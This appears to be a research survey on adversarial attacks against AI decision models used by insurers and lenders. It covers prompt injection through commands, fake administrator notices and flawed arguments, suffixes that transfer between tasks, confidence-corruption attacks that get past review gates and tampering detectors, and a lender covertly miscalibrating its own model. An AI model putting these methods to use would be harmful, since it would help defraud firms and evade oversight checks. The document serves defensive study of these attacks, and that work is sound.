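In one of the benchmark's support questions, a customer asks how many disposable virtual cards they can make per day, and Jev has to choose what a direct answer should contain. It chose "limit" with a confidence of 1.00. After the researchers added a bad argument that the answer must be the customer's account balance, it chose "balance" with a confidence of at least 0.96.

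Prompt injection is the practice of hiding instructions in text that a model will read, and many defences against it look for those instructions. An insurer can reasonably flag a claim form that contains an instruction to approve it, because an honest claimant has no reason to write one. But honest claimants do explain why their claims are valid, so a filter that removed every explanation would also remove evidence the model needs. Removing only the bad explanations would require telling them apart from the good ones, which is the task the insurer bought the model to do.

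Hu and colleagues used a keyword filter to search 536 flawed arguments for commands. The filter matched 17, and the other 519 still changed 77.6% of decisions.

Warning the model can also backfire. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested four decision models on 1,440 made-up web pages. Each page contained numbers and an outsider's comment that either stated a false answer or misrepresented what the numbers meant. The model had to do a calculation or comparison of the kind a business might use to check quotes or invoices. Telling Jev 1.13 to weigh the comment against the original records reduced how often false answers fooled it from 62.4% to 43.8%, but increased how often misrepresentations did from 60.7% to 66.7%. Telling it to ignore outside information altogether cut the combined rate from 61.6% to 10.1%. That instruction would suit a calculation with all the figures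 on file, but not an insurance claim, where the model has to consider the claimant's account of the accident.

Familiar attack phrases may be the smallest threat an insurer faces. In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) tested Jev with attack text written for other AI agents. The text succeeded in 1.8% of cases, and in none when they added a standard phrase telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions. Liu and colleagues tried several common injections in 10,240 paired tests on emails, and none changed a correct answer. The commands in JevAdvBench worked much better because the search fitted each one to its question, but the first attempt at a command still worked only about a quarter of the time.

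### Attacks that carry over to other models

Hu and colleagues tested the edits they had found against Jev on eight open models, without searching for new ones. The edits changed between 34.0% and 51.7% of those models' correct decisions. These figures are lower bounds, because an attacker who searched against each model directly would probably do better. A second model used to check the first may therefore fail on the same edits.

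Flawed arguments were the most effective single edit on five of the eight models. Two models that compare the meaning of the input with that of each option were less susceptible to commands, but near-miss options fooled them 83.9% and 60.6% of the time. Because these models measure similarity, they have trouble with a wrong option that closely resembles the right one.

An attack can also carry over between tasks. Liu and colleagues searched for suffixes, short pieces of text added to the end of a document, that would work on many documents. They found one using research papers and a question about computer science. Without further search, it changed 90% to 100% of Jev's answers on five other collections with questions on different subjects, such as whether a news story was about sport. That was their most striking case, and the average across all 72 pairs of collections was 18%. Still, a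 fraudster might be able to develop a suffix on a question of their own and never send a test claim to the insurer.

Training a model for calibration didn't make it more robust. Hu and colleagues compared two versions of an open model that differed only in an extra stage of reinforcement learning for calibration, which rewards the model for reporting accurate probabilities. Attacks succeeded 45.7% of the time against both. In another pair, attacks succeeded 2.6 percentage points more often against the version with reinforcement learning, and the whole increase came from commands. That version had also learned to reason before answering, so the comparison can't show which change was responsible. Neither model's extra training included attacks, so the results don't rule out a benefit from training that does.

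### How many wrong answers pass a confidence gate

Hu and colleagues also tested a confidence gate that acts on answers with a confidence of at least 0.8. They used questions that Jev had answered correctly and with enough confidence to pass. Without an attack, 99.4% of the answers stayed above the cut-off when the researchers asked again, and none was wrong. Under attack, coverage fell to 58.7% and selective risk rose to 23.5%. The share of attacked requests that end in a wrong automatic action is therefore:

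0.587 × 0.235 = 0.138, or 13.8%.

If the insurer received 1,000 such requests, its software would settle 587 and get about 138 of them wrong. The other 413 would go to reviewers, who would have seen almost none of them without the attack.

The 13.8% is an average over all twelve kinds of edit. The same multiplication gives very different results for individual kinds, and an attacker has no reason to use the ones that rarely work.

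| Edit | Coverage | Selective risk | Wrong automatic actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | 42.1% | 98.1% | 41.3% |
| Fake notice from an administrator | 32.1% | 95.7% | 30.7% |
| Flawed argument | 33.3% | 81.6% | 27.2% |
| Synonyms | 78.6% | 0.9% | 0.7% |

At a cut-off of 0.99, coverage falls to 37.7% and selective risk to 7.9%, so about 3% of attacked requests end in a wrong automatic action. The insurer would have to review more than six in ten attacked requests. The 3% figure may be too low, because the search stopped once an answer was clearly wrong. An attacker who knew about the gate could keep searching until the confidence was high enough to pass.

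### Why the published rates differ so much

Researchers attacked Jev in several studies in the autumn of 2026, and their success rates range from under 2% to over 80%.

| Study | Decisions | What the attacker could add | Attempts per decision | Success on Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Lim | An AI agent's next action | Existing attack text | 1 | 1.8% |
| Wu and Lim | The same | The same text with a fixed set of variations | Up to 25 | 3.5% |
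| Liu and colleagues | Questions about documents | A short suffix that can't name the subject | Up to 2,000 | 32% |
| Hu and colleagues | Support, moderation and other tasks | Twelve kinds of edit | Up to 1,024 | 46.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | Knowledge, reasoning and choice of tools | Natural-sounding sentences | Up to 64 | 61.4% |
| Li and colleagues | Calculations on web pages | A false answer or a misrepresentation | 2 | 78.8% to 86.4% |

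Xu and colleagues also attacked three other decision systems, with success rates of up to 73.2%. Li and colleagues counted an attack as successful if either of their two comments worked. Their range covers two versions of Jev, and success rates across all four models they tested ranged from 75.5% to 86.4%.

These rates can't be used to rank attack methods. *JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) notes that the permitted edits and budgets differed, so the gaps can't be attributed to the search method alone.

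Wu and Lim's attack success rate was low partly because the safe action usually started well ahead. Each case had three possible actions, and an attack succeeded only if Jev chose one particular harmful action. In 468 of the 510 cases, the safe action started well ahead and the attacker wrote only part of a longer document, and one attack succeeded. In 29 cases, the safe action was also well ahead but the attacker had written most of the text, and four attacks succeeded. In the remaining 13, the harmful action started close to the safe one or ahead of it, and all 13 attacks succeeded. Wu and Lim looked for this pattern after seeing the results, and most of the successes involved one kind of harmful request, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere. But the results suggest that an insurer should be most careful with borderline cases and cases where the claimant supplied nearly all the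 evidence.

The type of task can't explain the whole difference, because Xu and colleagues also attacked choices between software tools and changed 85.7% of Jev's correct answers there. Their search wrote new sentences for each case, put them in the user's own message, and aimed for the wrong option to which Jev already gave the highest probability. Wu and Lim put their text in the output of a tool, and their search could only rearrange a fixed set of additions around the original attack text. It raised the average probability of the harmful action from 0.043 to 0.084, still far too low to change most decisions.

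More attempts help an attacker who can keep producing new text. In Xu and colleagues' tests, adding a single sentence written without a target changed 2.2% of Jev's correct answers, adding one aimed at a particular wrong option changed 16.9%, and the full search changed 61.4%. For 91.6% of 250 successful additions, at least two of three human judges found the text natural and agreed that it left the right answer unchanged.

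The attackers in Liu and colleagues' study had far more attempts, but could use only 32 tokens and no words naming the subject. Most of their successes came after more than 1,000 attempts, but 2,000 attempts on an email took about two minutes and cost about 10 cents.

Li and colleagues got high success rates with two prepared comments, so an attacker doesn't always need many attempts. However, their attacker knew the figures and the correct answer and could write a false claim to match. The comment that gave a false answer worked better on hard calculations, which the model couldn't easily check, while the one that misrepresented the figures worked better on easy calculations, where the model did the arithmetic correctly but used the wrong numbers.

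An update to the model can reduce one weakness and increase another. Between Jev 1.13 and 1.14, the success rate of false answers fell from 62.5% to 18.9%, while that of misrepresentations rose from 60.7% to 70.6%. An insurer that tested only one kind of comment could easily misjudge the new version. It would learn more by testing its own questions, giving testers the same freedom and number of attempts as its real claimants, and repeating the test after each update.

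### Manipulating a company's accounts

Attackers can edit financial figures as well as text. Raff and colleagues studied a struggling company that files its own annual report and wants it to show investors higher earnings per share and regulators a lower M-score. The company knows both formulas, so it can calculate the effect of every change without sending anyone a query.

The M-score adds up eight weighted ratios from the accounts. A score of −2.50 suggests that manipulation is unlikely, and a score above −1.78 suggests that it is likely. The ratio with the largest weight measures how much of a company's profit isn't backed by cash:

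M-score = −4.84 + 4.679 × (net income − operating cash flow) / total assets + seven other terms.

Suppose a company with assets of 100 million and an M-score of −2.50 invents 10 million of profit. If nothing else changes, the score rises by 4.679 × 0.10, or about 0.47, to −2.03. With about 15.4 million of invented profit, the score crosses the threshold of −1.78. Inflating earnings therefore tends to expose the company, which has to change other entries to bring the score back down.

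The researchers worked with two accountants and a lawyer to define changes like those in real frauds, and required the accounts to stay consistent. They capped the change to any basic entry at between 5% and 40%, depending on the test, whereas some real frauds have involved changes of more than 70%. They altered 979 years of reports from 402 companies with confirmed fraud. A search that aimed only to raise earnings also lowered the M-score in at most 13.3% of years. Their method, which concentrates on whichever goal is lagging, did both in 49% to 66% of years.

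The researchers' main finding is that in about half of cases, a company could inflate its earnings by 100% to 200% while cutting its fraud score by 15%. The average increase in earnings was much smaller, at 33% to 58%. They calculated these percentages in an unusual way, dividing each change by the average size of the old and new figures, so a rise from 1 to 3 counts as 100%, and any change from a loss to a profit counts as 200%, the maximum.

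A more important limit for a decision gate is that Raff and colleagues counted any fall in the M-score as a success, whether or not it crossed the threshold. A 15% cut takes a score of −2.50 to about −2.90, but that company was already below the threshold of −1.78. The same cut takes a score of −1.00 only to about −1.16, which would still be flagged. The study shows that a company can raise its earnings without looking more suspicious, but not how many flagged companies could lower their scores enough to pass.

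The researchers also added a simpler fraud formula with three ratios. When they searched for changes that met all three goals at once, they succeeded in up to 62.7% of years. They consider even these rates fairly low compared with attacks on image and language models, and suggest that formulas with few inputs leave an attacker less room to manipulate the score. Large companies must pass an audit, in which accountants can compare the reported stock, debts and sales with the underlying records. The study didn't test whether the altered reports would pass one.

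## Can confidence be corrupted while the answer stays the same?

An attacker can change a model's confidence without changing its answer. If the attacker lowers the model's confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones, a pipeline with a confidence gate will send the right answers to reviewers and act on the wrong ones. The model makes no more mistakes than before, so a firm that monitors only its accuracy sees nothing unusual.

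A fraudster can use this kind of attack only when the model already gives the wrong answer. Suppose the insurer's model classifies a false claim as honest with a confidence of 0.70. The insurer pays automatically only above 0.94, so the claim goes to a person, who may spot the fraud. If the fraudster can raise the confidence to 0.95, the software pays the claim without anyone reading it.

### A lender that acts only when it is sure

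Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, presented what they believed was the first attack aimed only at confidence. Their example is a company that lends to the people its model is most confident will repay. An attacker who wants to bankrupt the company tries to make it lend to as many people who will default as possible.

Suppose the model predicts that 1,000 applicants will repay, and is right about 900 of them. The company lends to the 600 with the highest confidence, and 12 of those default, which is a selective risk of 2%. If the attacker raises the confidence of the 100 wrong predictions above that of the right ones, the model still predicts that all 1,000 will repay and is still right about 900. But the 600 loans now include all 100 defaulters, so selective risk rises to 16.7%.

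Galil and El-Yaniv point out that an ordinary attack, which changes the model's answers, would lower its accuracy and might set off an alarm, while theirs wouldn't. That is true of an alarm based on accuracy over all predictions. A lender that tracked defaults among the loans it had made would notice the change, but only months after paying out the money.

For example, a model that sorts photographs of cats and dogs draws a boundary between the two, and its confidence grows with a photograph's distance from that boundary. The attacker slightly alters each photograph, moving correctly classified ones towards the boundary without crossing it and misclassified ones further away. Very small alterations are enough because no photograph has to cross the boundary. The attack can also partly succeed, since the ranking of answers by confidence gets worse each time a wrong answer overtakes a right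 one.

Galil and El-Yaniv tested this on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. In one test, the attacker could see only the target's answers and used ten other models of the same design to prepare the altered images. The target's accuracy stayed at 76.01%, but its average selective risk, taken over every possible cut-off, rose from 7.0% to 45.7%. The shared design helped the attacker. Against four targets of other designs, the same attack raised the average risk from between 7% and 9% to between 30% and 36%.

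An attacker with full access to the model could do more. One model was wrong on about 22% of the photographs. The strongest attack moved nearly all of these mistakes to the top of the model's confidence ranking, so almost all of its most confident 20% of answers were wrong. Another model, SelectiveNet, learns during training which cases to reject. An attack raised the share of errors among the cases it accepted from 0.67% to 8.29%, while its accuracy over all cases stayed at 93.54%.

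The attack's main weakness is that the attacker has to know which answers are right. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest using a second accurate model as a guide, or ignoring correctness and raising the confidence of every approval while lowering that of every refusal. The problem is smaller for a fraudster than for a saboteur, because someone who files a false claim already knows it is false.

### Four attacks on calibration

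*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) divides these attacks into four types and measures how much each can worsen a model's calibration. The table gives the results for a ResNet, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The attacker could see the model's probabilities but not its inner workings, and could make only small changes to each image. Accuracy was 88.1% throughout.

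| Attack | Effect on confidence | ECE | Average confidence | Average queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.052 | 91.6% | None |
| Underconfidence | Lowers it for every answer | 0.540 | 46.5% | 74.3 |
| Overconfidence | Raises it for every answer | 0.124 | 99.6% | 16.0 |
| Maximum miscalibration | Lowers it for right answers and raises it for wrong ones | 0.606 | 50.2% | 72.9 |
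| Random confidence | Moves each answer towards a random level | 0.558 | 51.4% | 68.9 |

The maximum ECE depends on the model's accuracy, q, and the number of classes, K. An attacker would reach it by giving every wrong answer the highest possible confidence and every right answer the lowest.

A wrong answer can have a confidence of 1 and has an accuracy of 0, so its gap can be as large as 1. A right answer has an accuracy of 1. Its confidence can't fall below 1/K, because the model picks the class with the highest probability, and the highest of K probabilities that add up to one is at least 1/K. The gap for a right answer can therefore be no larger than 1 − 1/K. Wrong answers make up a share 1 − q of the total and right answers a share q, so the ceiling is:

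(1 − q) × 1 + q × (1 − 1/K) = 1 − q/K.

Grouping the answers, as the ECE does, can't raise the figure, but it can lower it when gaps in opposite directions fall in the same group and partly cancel. Here nothing cancels, because the right answers fall in a low-confidence group and the wrong ones in a high-confidence group.

For the ResNet, the ceiling is 1 − 0.881/100, or about 0.99. The strongest attack reached only 0.606 because Obadinma and colleagues limited the number of attempts. A model that only chooses between paying and blocking has a much lower ceiling, because its confidence in the option it chooses can't fall below one half. At 90% accuracy, that ceiling is 1 − 0.9/2 = 0.55.

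The overconfidence attack could easily cause the most wrong automatic actions of the four, even though it has by far the lowest ECE. If average confidence is 99.6%, a gate with a cut-off of 0.9 would act on at least 95% of answers, including most of the roughly 12% that are wrong.

Overconfidence can even make the ECE look better. Obadinma and colleagues attacked a vision transformer, a newer design of image classifier, on the same photographs. Before the attack it was underconfident, with an average confidence of 88.2% and an accuracy of 93.5%. The overconfidence attack raised its average confidence to 97.4% and reduced its ECE from 0.064 to 0.043. An insurer that monitored only the ECE would have seen an improvement while its gate let more mistakes through.

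### Why lowering confidence costs less

The table's figure of 16 queries per image for raising confidence is misleadingly low, because many answers already had almost full confidence and could barely be raised further. The median was a single query. For a fairer comparison, Obadinma and colleagues took images that started at about the same confidence and tried to move each image's confidence up or down by ten percentage points.

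| Model and starting confidence | Average queries to lower it | Average queries to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 80% | 6.5 | 9.8 |
| ResNet, 90% | 8.5 | 36.5 |
| Vision transformer, 80% | 8.8 | 55.8 |
| Vision transformer, 90% | 20.0 | 883.7 |

Part of the explanation is how classifiers calculate probabilities. They start from a raw score for each class, and adding a fixed amount to the winning class's score multiplies its odds by a fixed factor. At 90% confidence, the odds are 9 to 1. To lower confidence to 80%, where the odds are 4 to 1, the attacker has to divide the odds by 2.25. Raising confidence to 99%, where the odds are 99 to 1, means multiplying them by 11, which takes about three times as large a change in the raw score. Confidence can't reach exactly 100%.

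This fits the ResNet fairly well. It predicts that raising confidence from 80% should take about 1.5 times as many queries as lowering it, as the experiment found. It can't explain why the vision transformer needed 44 times as many queries at 90%.

A saboteur trying to overload the insurer's reviewers therefore needs fewer attempts than a fraudster trying to get a doubtful claim over a high cut-off.

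### Whether detectors notice

Obadinma and colleagues tried three existing detectors that look for signs of tampering in an input on the CIFAR-100 attacks. Each score below is the chance that a detector rates a random tampered image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| What the detector examines | Attack that changes the answer | Underconfidence | Overconfidence | Maximum miscalibration |
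|---|---|---|---|---|
| The image's nearest neighbours | 90.1% | 54.2% | 63.9% | 54.5% |
| Distance from typical images | 99.8% | 90.2% | 78.1% | 89.4% |
| Frequency patterns | 100% | 70.5% | 52.3% | 71.6% |

The detector that was perfect against ordinary attacks performed close to chance against overconfidence attacks. This is probably because an ordinary attack has to change an image enough for the model to assign it to another class, while an overconfidence attack leaves the predicted class unchanged. However, the results varied a lot with the data and the method. When the attacker had full access to the model and the images were photographs of traffic signs, the same three detectors scored between 87% and 99%.

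### Models that answer questions about images

A vision-language model writes an answer to a written question about an image. For example, an insurer might ask one whether a photograph shows damage to the rear bumper. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, attacked four such models on three sets of questions. They made small changes to the image alone and rejected any that altered even one character of the answer.

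For each model and set of questions, the experiment used 1,000 answers, half of them right. There were seven measures of confidence, including the probability of the answer's words and small classifiers trained on the model's internal activity. A useful measure gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Before the attack, the median measure ranked a right answer above a wrong one between 72% and 83% of the time. Afterwards, it did so at most 9% of the time in all twelve combinations of model and questions. Of the 84 individual results after the attack, 83 were below 50%, which is worse than a coin toss.

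The attack might have changed what the model was about to write, with the answer staying the same only by chance. To test this, Khanmohammadi and colleagues also required the probabilities of all possible next words to stay close to their original values. On one of the measures, 62% of the effect remained on average. A model's confidence can therefore change greatly even when its answer stays the same and its next-word probabilities stay nearly the same.

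The researchers then built a confidence gate with a fixed cut-off that accepted 10% of wrong answers when there was no attack. In the worst case, the attack made the gate accept 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. On one model and set of questions, accuracy among accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%. Half of the answers in these tests were wrong, a higher share than most firms would see, so the researchers also adjusted the results to each model's natural error rate. The gate did worse than accepting every answer in all 12 combinations when the attack targeted the confidence measure the gate used, and in 8 of the 12 when it targeted a different measure.

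These results assume that the attacker knows which answers are right. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tried an attacker who doesn't know this and simply lowers high confidence and raises low confidence. On the two measures they could test fairly, a right answer then outranked a wrong one only 26% to 46% of the time. The attack works because the original confidence is already a good indicator of which answers are right. If right answers outrank wrong ones 80% of the time, exactly reversing the order reduces that to 20%. This attack can therefore do more damage to a more informative measure.

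Most claimants couldn't carry out this attack, because it requires full access to the model's inner workings and a separate search for each image. Images altered for one model also had little effect on others. An insurer that runs a freely downloadable model is more exposed than one that uses a closed service, because a fraudster can download the same model and prepare photographs at home. Compressing the photographs again on arrival would help somewhat. Strong compression reduced the range over which the attacker could move the confidence by between a quarter and two thirds.

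When answers ran to dozens of words, the classifiers trained on internal activity still ranked right answers above wrong ones on two of the four models, but only 58% to 62% of the time. Khanmohammadi and colleagues couldn't find a property of the models that explained which ones resisted.

### Confidence that a model states in words

Some services return text without probabilities, so developers ask the model to state its confidence, such as "90%", next to its answer. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested how easily an attacker can lower that number. They used 200 medical questions, 200 that invite common misconceptions, and 200 that need several steps of reasoning.

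The researchers asked models for their confidence in four ways. The model could state it directly, reason first, give a confidence for each step of its reasoning, or answer several times so they could take an average. Most of the tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with checks on the larger Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. All four models date from 2024 or earlier.

One attack replaced, swapped or removed words in the question and kept the changes that lowered the model's stated confidence. It lowered confidence on 42.5% of questions, by an average of 17.6 percentage points. It also changed 42% of the answers that had been right, so the drop in confidence often came with a different answer. GPT-4o was less affected. The same attack lowered its confidence on 37.9% of questions, by an average of 11.1 points, and changed 13.3% of its right answers.

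Another attack added a short series of words to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. In the most extreme case, Llama-3-8B's average confidence fell by 29.5 points, but every originally correct answer also changed. A more natural-sounding version came closer to lowering confidence without changing answers. In its best result on GPT-3.5, average confidence fell by 16.7 points and only 5.1% of the originally correct answers changed. A customer normally can't edit the system prompt, so this attack would suit an insider or an intruder better than a claimant.

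Obadinma and Zhu only tried to lower confidence, partly because the models were already so confident that there was little room to raise it. Their results therefore provide evidence about overloading reviewers but little about false payments.

A more basic problem is that stated confidence can be nearly independent of the question. When Obadinma and Zhu removed words one at a time, starting with the most important, average confidence changed by less than 15% even after most of the question was gone, while the answers changed much more. By contrast, phrases that asked the model to express confidence differently caused very large shifts in confidence. An attacker who can insert such a phrase into the model's input may not need to search for a subtler attack.

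Confidence scores from newer models that reason at length before answering can be just as uninformative. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) finds that these scores cluster around 93% to 95% whether or not the answer is right. Even without an attack, a gate with a cut-off of 0.90 would let nearly all of those answers through, including the wrong ones. With a cut-off of 0.94, which cases a person sees would depend on small and mostly meaningless differences in score.

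### When the operator is the attacker

A firm can also corrupt the confidence of its own model. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid a certain group of people. Because refusing them openly might attract a regulator's attention, the lender trains its model to report low confidence on their applications. It then sends them to a slow review with heavy demands for paperwork until many give up. The lender's records show few refusals, and the reviews look like caution.

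The researchers built an attack of this kind, called Mirage. The lender trains an ordinary model, then trains it further with two goals. For most applicants, the model learns to predict as well as it can. For the chosen group, it learns to spread its probability almost evenly over the possible answers, with slightly more on the right one. With two possible answers, it might give the right one 60% and the wrong one 40%. The prediction is still correct, but if the lender acts only on predictions with confidence above 80%, everyone in the group goes to review.

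| What the model predicts | Targeted group | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a loan will be repaid | People under 35 with credit scores below 600 who want a home improvement loan | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.009, 0.029 |
| Whether income exceeds $50,000 | Married people in professional specialty jobs | 85.0%, 84.9% | 0.011, 0.023 |
| A person's age group from a photograph | White men | 56.9%, 57.0% | 0.067, 0.173 |
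| The type of object in a photograph | Willow trees | 84.0%, 83.9% | 0.066, 0.182 |

Checking accuracy separately for each group wouldn't expose the lender either, because the loan model was right for 93.6% of the targeted applicants before the attack and 93.7% after it.

The attack leaves a trace in calibration, because the model's accuracy on these people is far higher than its confidence. Rabanser and colleagues propose that an auditor check for this using past cases with known outcomes. The auditor sorts the cases into bands by confidence, as for the ECE, but flags the model if the gap between confidence and accuracy in any one band exceeds a preset limit.

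Checking each band matters because the overall ECE can hide miscalibration in a small group. After the attack, the loan model's ECE was 0.029, lower than the untouched ResNet's in the earlier experiments. In the band where the lender placed its targets, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.114. This is still much smaller than the difference between 60% confidence and 94% accuracy, presumably because the band also contained people about whom the model was truly unsure. An auditor who allowed gaps of up to 0.15 would have passed this lender.

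A dishonest lender could also cheat the audit by reporting false confidences, while an honest one might refuse to hand over a valuable model. The researchers address both problems with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The lender first commits to a model, so it cannot substitute another during the audit. It then proves that each confidence came from that model, that each case is in the correct band, and that every gap is within the limit. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

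Rabanser and colleagues prove that the owner of a neural network can alter its confidence for any chosen range of inputs, such as a range of ages and credit scores, without changing its behaviour elsewhere. Without the calibration check, a proof that the model ran correctly would only confirm that the lender had correctly run a corrupted model.

How long the proof takes depends heavily on the size of the model. It takes 0.42 seconds per case for the loan model, so an audit of 1,000 cases would take about seven minutes. For the model that estimates age from photographs, the researchers report 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of data per case. At that rate, 1,000 cases would take almost four days on one machine.

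The audit can also miss the attack. If the auditor's data contains few people from the targeted group, the gap may not show up. A lender can use a milder version of Mirage, which is harder to detect but separates the group less cleanly from everyone else. And failing the audit doesn't prove bad intent, since models often become miscalibrated by accident.

The willow result suggests that a careful attacker could be harder to catch than these experiments imply. Willows made up 1% of the images, and changing the confidence of 1% of cases can move the ECE by at most 0.02, but the ECE rose by almost 0.12. Either the extra training also changed the model's confidence in other images, or the test data contained a larger share of willows. A lender that changed the model's confidence only for its chosen group would shift the ECE less.

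For loans, the auditor would also have trouble finding suitable cases. The auditor needs to know whether people like the targeted applicants repay, but applicants who give up during the review never receive a loan. The evidence about such people gets older as long as the lender keeps them out.

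## Does sending uncertain cases to a reviewer stop the attack?

A confidence gate, which sends uncertain cases to a reviewer, stops an attack only if the model has lower confidence in the wrong answers the attack causes than in its usual right answers. Without an attacker, wrong answers usually do have lower confidence, and the gate works well. Under attack, the result depends heavily on the model and on whether the attacker knows about the gate. An attacker can also use the gate to send the firm's reviewers more cases than they can read.

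### How well gates work on ordinary cases

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate for deciding which of two AI-written answers is better. Jev judged each pair first, and its verdict stood if its confidence was at least 0.9. Otherwise the pair went to GPT-6 Astra, a slower model that costs about 277 times as much per judgment. The researchers chose the cut-off using 96 pairs and tested it on 1,610 others.

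Jev alone was right on 90.9% of the pairs and made about 146 errors. The gate sent 507 pairs (31.5%) to GPT-6, and those contained about 124 of the errors (85%). Jev settled the other 1,103 pairs and got about 22 wrong, a selective risk of about 2%, compared with an error rate of about a quarter on the pairs it passed on. The two models together scored 93.4% at 41% of the cost of GPT-6 alone, which scored 92.5%. They could beat GPT-6 because Jev was right about some of the pairs that GPT-6 got wrong.

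The gate also worked on harder material. On 570 pairs from two new collections, Jev scored 76.1% and GPT-6 scored 90.2%. The researchers used 100 labelled pairs from each collection to set stricter cut-offs of 0.95 and 0.99, and the combined system then matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly. However, it had to send 74% of the pairs to GPT-6, so it saved only about a quarter of the cost.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) proves that a system that accepts only confident verdicts can guarantee a level of agreement with human judges that its user chooses in advance. But this kind of guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the ones used to set the confidence cut-off, and an attacker's cases may not.

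Jev's confidence was less reliable when the worse answer was more elaborately written, even in a test where nobody had searched for wording that would fool it. Among verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9, Jev was wrong 7.9% of the time when the worse answer was the more elaborate one, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was. The second judge was another model, which doesn't get tired or fall behind, so these results don't show how well a team of human reviewers would do.

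### When review deters cheating

A review gate might also discourage people from cheating. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) adds a review option to the strategic classification game that Hardt and colleagues studied.

Suppose 4,000 loan applicants have true scores spread evenly from −2 to 2, and those above 0 will repay. Applicants can pad their scores without changing whether they will repay. Approval is worth 1 to an applicant, and padding a score by d costs γ × d², so nobody will pad a score by more than K = 1/√γ, where the cost reaches 1. A wrong decision costs the lender 1, and a review costs 0.3.

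If K is 1 and the lender approves everyone who scores 0 or above, the 1,000 applicants between −1 and 0 pad their scores up to 0, and the lender wrongly approves them all. The lender could instead approve automatically at 1 or above, refuse automatically at −1 or below, and review everyone in between. No unqualified applicant could then pad their score up to 1, so the lender would review the 1,000 applicants between −1 and 0. This would cost 300 in total, compared with 1,000 for wrongly approving them.

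Part of this improvement comes at the expense of qualified applicants with scores between 0 and 1, who now have to pad their scores up to 1 to avoid a review. This padding costs them a third of the value of the loan on average.

The benefit shrinks as padding gets cheaper. The table compares K = 1 with K = 3, where the lender's best policy is to approve automatically only at the top score of 2.

| Furthest an applicant will move a score | Review option | Unqualified applicants approved | Cost to the lender | Total padding by unqualified applicants |
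|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 1 | Yes | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| 3 | No | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 | Yes | 1,000 | 1,300 | 2,500 |

At K = 3, review halves the number of unqualified applicants who cheat, but those who still cheat have to pad more, so total padding rises. Above K = 4, every applicant can reach any cut-off, and the review option saves the lender nothing.

Alkarmi and colleagues prove that a review option never makes the designer worse off if the designer uses it in the best way, because the designer can always choose to review nobody. But in their model, every review costs the same, however many there are, and no attacker tries to fill the review queue. Attacks on typed decision models are also probably at the low end of the range of attack costs. Birur and colleagues spent between 0.2 and 2 cents on each decision they changed.

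### Forcing a chosen wrong answer

In JevBreak, Birur and colleagues measured how much control an attacker can gain over a decision by adding text to the record being judged. They used 240 records from 16 tasks, such as routing a customer's complaint, classifying a contract clause, or deciding whether a string in a program is a real password. The attacker could add text to the end of one field and see the resulting probabilities. The rest of the record, the question and the permitted answers stayed the same. The added text presented the matter as already settled in favour of a wrong answer.

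The researchers treated each wrong answer as a separate target, so a record with six permitted answers had five targets. The 240 records had 990 targets in total. An attack counted as a success only if the model had answered correctly beforehand and then gave the exact wrong answer the attacker wanted. This test is stricter than counting any error as a success, and closer to what a fraudster needs. A garage that wants an insurer's software to class its invoice as routine gains nothing if the software classes it as a theft claim.

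"Full control" is the share of initially correct records on which the attacker could force every possible wrong answer, using a separate attack for each answer. The last column of the table shows how many of the 240 records the model got right and no attack could change.

| Model | Accuracy without attack | Targeted success | Full control | Right and unchanged by any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
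| Jev 1.14 | 99.2% | 31.6% | 20.2% | 39.6% |
| Jev 1.13 | 98.3% | 36.6% | 21.9% | 35.0% |
| strands-2B | 90.4% | 57.3% | 39.6% | 10.8% |
| clef | 95.4% | 69.1% | 37.6% | 8.7% |
| decider-4b | 90.8% | 78.9% | 58.5% | 8.3% |
| gpt-6-luna | 95.0% | 88.2% | 77.2% | 1.7% |
| GLiNER2.5 | 65.0% | 99.4% | 98.1% | 0% |

A model's ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to how well it resists attacks. Clef and gpt-6-luna were almost equally accurate without an attack, but attacks succeeded 19 percentage points more often against gpt-6-luna.

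An attacker can gain full control much more easily when there are few permitted answers, since a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer to force. On records with at least five wrong answers, the attacker had full control of 2 out of 105 with Jev 1.14, 66 out of 103 with gpt-6-luna, and all 93 with GLiNER2.5. Nearly all of Jev's full-control cases therefore came from records with fewer wrong answers. An insurer that uses gpt-6-luna to route claims among six or more departments should assume that a claimant can often choose the department.

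The attack's success also depended on the kind of decision. Against Jev, it succeeded on only 3% to 9% of targets in three tasks where the text largely determines the answer, such as identifying what a complaint is about. When the models had to pick which file a software fix had changed, the attack succeeded on at least 83% of targets for all seven, probably because several files were plausible and the added text didn't contradict anything in the record.

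A firm that tested these models only with direct commands would badly underestimate the danger. A direct command produced the attacker's answer on 1.2% of gpt-6-luna's targets. Adding a false claim that someone had already made the decision raised the rate to 68.2%, with no searching and a single attempt.

Birur and colleagues also attacked gpt-6-luna through OpenAI's ordinary chat interface. Targeted success fell from 88.2% to 76.5%, and to about 60% when the model reasoned before answering. The two interfaces differ in several ways, so the experiment can't show which difference lowered the success rate. The chat interface returned no probabilities, so the researchers had to ask each question nine times and count the answers, which would give a confidence gate only a rough number.

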